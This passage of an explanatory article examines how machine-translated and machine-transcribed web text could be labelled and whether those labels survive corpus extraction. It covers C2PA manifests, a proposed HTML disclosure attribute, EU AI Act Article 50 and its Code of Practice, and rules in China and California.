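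Storing a label in the text as invisible characters could cause problems in training data. A 3,000-byte manifest becomes 3,000 invisible characters, which take up almost 12,000 bytes in the usual encoding, compared with about 28,000 for the adviser's entire talk. Builders don't want a model to learn thousands of meaningless characters, so a cleaning program should remove them, but only after another program has read the label.

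A publisher can also store the manifest in a separate repository, where text extraction can't destroy the label. C2PA suggests this for formats that can't contain a manifest. The builder would still need a way to match the extracted text to its manifest, and an exact match would fail if the extractor had changed even the spacing.

Content credentials are more common for images than for text. Anthropic attaches them to supported files that Claude creates, such as PNG and JPEG images, and relies on a watermark for ordinary text. No large translation or captioning service seems to attach content credentials to web page text.

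### Proposals for labelling AI text on web pages

In January, Weekly (2026) proposed an HTML attribute, "ai-disclosure", with four values: "none", "ai-assisted", "ai-generated" and "autonomous". It can apply to any part of a page, so a newspaper could label an AI-written summary beside a reporter's article. According to Search Engine Journal, two earlier proposals cover only larger units: a tag for the whole page and a header that the server sends with the page.

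None of these labels is an established standard. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, took up the subject in February, but in June it was still planning to discuss candidate mechanisms, according to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure*. Anyone can join such a group, and its work doesn't necessarily represent the views of W3C's members.

The four values fit translations poorly. They form a scale from no AI involvement to no human oversight, but the adviser supplied all the content of the Spanish page and software chose every word. One honest site owner might label it "ai-assisted" and another "ai-generated". Separate values for machine translation and machine transcription would remove the doubt, and the group could still add them.

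### What would remain of the labels

Here is how each label could apply to the adviser's talk, and where a builder could find it after a crawl.

| Label | On the adviser's talk | Where it would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Language tag | `lang="es-t-en-t0-und"` on the Spanish page | Archived HTML |
| Caption track type | "ASR" on the original video | The video platform's records |
| Comment in the caption file | "NOTE Generated by speech recognition" | The caption file, if the site publishes it |
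| C2PA link | A line in the head of any of the thirteen pages | Archived HTML and probably Common Crawl's metadata files |
| C2PA invisible characters | The end of the text on any page | Possibly the extracted text |
| Proposed HTML attribute | `ai-disclosure="ai-generated"` on the Spanish text | Archived HTML |
| Proposed header | A line in the server's response | Common Crawl's WARC and WAT files |
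| Visible sentence | "Translated by AI" above the Spanish text | The extracted text, if the extractor keeps short lines |

Plain-text extraction removes HTML attributes and everything in the head of the page. A builder could search for the header in bulk in Common Crawl's WAT files, without downloading the much larger archived pages.

The simplest label, a plain statement in the text, may last the longest. An English article by Il Sole 24 Ore (2026), an Italian newspaper, has the words "Translated by AI" near the top, and they survive in extracted text. The association's small print, alone under a video, would probably have been lost. A builder can test this by making a page with all eight labels and running it through the extractor. To keep the labels that the extractor drops, the pipeline has to read them from the archive and save them in an extra field of each record.

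Most of these disclosures, like the labels on synthetic datasets, would describe only the last step in producing a text. Even a perfect translation tag on the Spanish page wouldn't show that the English source was a speech recogniser's transcript.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Legal requirements could make labels common. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers (organisations that offer AI systems under their own name) to ensure that synthetic text, images, audio and video are "marked in a machine-readable format" and detectable as synthetic. The rule also covers providers based elsewhere if they offer their systems in the EU. Providers that break it can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

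The EU's transparency obligations for AI systems have exceptions for systems that assist with standard editing and for those that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. Section 4.3 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) gives examples of both. The list of exempt outputs includes "AI-generated translations of text" and "Transcriptions of conversations".

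| Output | Does the provider have to mark it? |
|---|---|
| Corrected grammar and spelling | No |
| Translation | No |
| Transcription of a conversation | No |
| Subtitles and captions for video | Not mentioned, but probably no |
| Very short text, such as a caption for an image | No |
| Summary | Yes |
| Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |

The entry for image captions comes from a different part of the guidelines, which excludes single words, data labels and other very short outputs. It doesn't cover captions for speech, which probably fall under the exception for transcription, since captioning a talk preserves its meaning as transcribing a conversation does. Translated subtitles would then combine two exempt steps, transcription and translation. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

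The exception depends on the task, not the system. If a chatbot translates one page and writes another from a prompt, its provider has to mark only the second. But a "translation" that adds new material probably doesn't qualify, because the Commission treats changes to meaning, style or intent as substantial. This would rule out some chatbot translations on Wikipedia, which contain paragraphs that weren't in the original.

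It is harder to tell whether the exemption covers transcripts with mistakes. The Commission exempts transcription on the grounds that it doesn't alter the meaning. The adviser's captions reverse her advice, but presumably they are still exempt. A provider can't tell which of its transcripts contain such errors, or it would correct them, so a rule that depended on the accuracy of each transcript would be unworkable.

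All thirteen pages of the adviser's talk could therefore appear today without a machine-readable mark and without anyone breaching Article 50(2). If the association had instead asked a chatbot to turn the captions into a lively article, the chatbot's provider would probably have had to mark the article.

### Disclosure to readers

Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system professionally, to tell readers when AI generated or manipulated a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

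The European Commission lists a human-reviewed machine translation of a human-written article among the texts that satisfy this condition. This implies that an unreviewed translation of the same article may need a label, even though its provider doesn't have to mark it. Consumer safety and public health count as matters of public interest, so a page about when sheep can return to a treated field might qualify. If it does, the farmers' association would have to disclose that the page was machine-translated or have the translation reviewed.

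A review has to include a fact check by someone who knows the subject. Correcting the Spanish grammar wouldn't be enough. A vet who read the page carefully would have a fair chance of noticing "fifty days".

These labels are for human readers, so they may be missing from a corpus. The EU offers publishers three label icons to choose from. If a site displays the icon as an image, a text extractor will drop it, but it may keep a written sentence.

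### Dates

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus gave some providers until 2 December to start marking their output. Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) explain that the extension covered only generative systems on the market before 2 August. A translation service launched in September therefore had no extra time to mark any output that needed marking. Publishers with a duty to inform readers had no extra time either.

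The deferral has now ended, so the marking rule covers both old and new systems. Nobody has to mark older output retroactively. For text on matters of public interest, the date of publication counts. If the association made a translation in July and published it unreviewed in October, it might still have to label it.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted a voluntary code, published on 10 June 2026, to help companies comply with Article 50. The code normally requires two kinds of mark, signed metadata and a watermark, but ordinary text needs only one because copied and pasted text can't carry metadata reliably. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), providers have to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens.

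That threshold suits essays better than translations and transcripts, which must be much longer before a detector can find a watermark in them. If the Commission had not exempted translations and transcripts, many would have carried undetectable watermarks.

The code also mentions logging, in which a provider keeps a record of its output and checks suspect text against it. PLMJ, another law firm, notes that logging suits text better than fingerprinting does, but that neither is enough alone. Logging is attractive for translations because it works even when the system had little choice of wording. It would fail if someone edited the text heavily, and a short sentence might match by coincidence.

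According to IPTC (2026), which develops metadata standards for news media, signatories to the code have to keep existing metadata marks, where feasible, when their AI system transforms marked content. This would help labels survive a chain of systems. If the adviser's captions had carried a signed label and the plug-in's operator had been a signatory, the Spanish page should have kept the label. But the measure concerns content that an AI system turns into an output, and it doesn't appear to cover a program that extracts text for a training corpus.

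Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a shared detector, a common way of sending queries, or a public marker in the content that identifies the right detector. A builder would then not have to run every company's detector on every page. Detection must in principle be free, but the guarantee of unlimited free use is for groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers. It doesn't clearly cover a company that wants to check ten billion documents.

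Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the part of the code for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). So has EasyTranslate, a translation company, but DeepL isn't on the list. The companies that make general models matter most to corpus builders, because a provider may find it simpler to watermark everything, as Anthropic does with Claude, than to recognise which requests are translations.

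### Readers' needs and corpus builders' needs

The exception for translation fits the rule's purpose. The Commission wants people to be able to tell AI-generated content from human content so that they are less likely to be deceived or manipulated. A Spanish farmer who reads a faithful translation of the adviser's talk isn't deceived about anything important, because a real expert said it. An "AI-generated" label might mislead the farmer into thinking that AI wrote the talk. If such labels appeared on every translated page, readers would also learn to ignore them.

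A corpus builder, by contrast, may be happy with the adviser's knowledge but wary of unidiomatic phrases such as *al final del día*, which can appear even in a translation that is faithful to the source. The Commission's list of people who benefit from marking includes researchers, platforms, media and rightsholders, but not developers who need to sort training data. The list isn't exhaustive, but nothing in the guidelines suggests that training data influenced the rule.

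Readers also have some interest in a label. A farmer who knew that software had produced the number "fifty" might check it before moving the sheep. The argument for the exception is strongest when translations are accurate, but readers of languages that software handles poorly are the most likely to encounter bad ones.

A hidden "machine-translated" label would help corpus builders without alarming readers, and the language tag already provides one. Makers of translation plug-ins are the obvious people to add it, because a single update could label thousands of websites. Site owners might resist if they feared that search engines would rank labelled pages lower. A request from the large corpus builders might be a more realistic first step than a new law, though they would have to start reading the tag.

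### Rules in China and California

China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Its mandatory standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see, from implicit ones in a file's metadata or in the content itself. An explicit label on text must be text or a superscript, so it is more likely to survive extraction than an icon, though a filter can still remove it as boilerplate.

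The Chinese rules seem to have no exception for translation like the Commission's, so a translation needs a label if it counts as "generated or synthesised" content. A language model does generate the words of a translation, but a rule aimed at content that might confuse the public could reasonably exclude translations. Corpus builders therefore can't assume that unlabelled Chinese text is free of machine translation.

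California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio but doesn't cover text. A dubbed version of the adviser's talk might need a mark, but the translated script the synthetic voice read would not.
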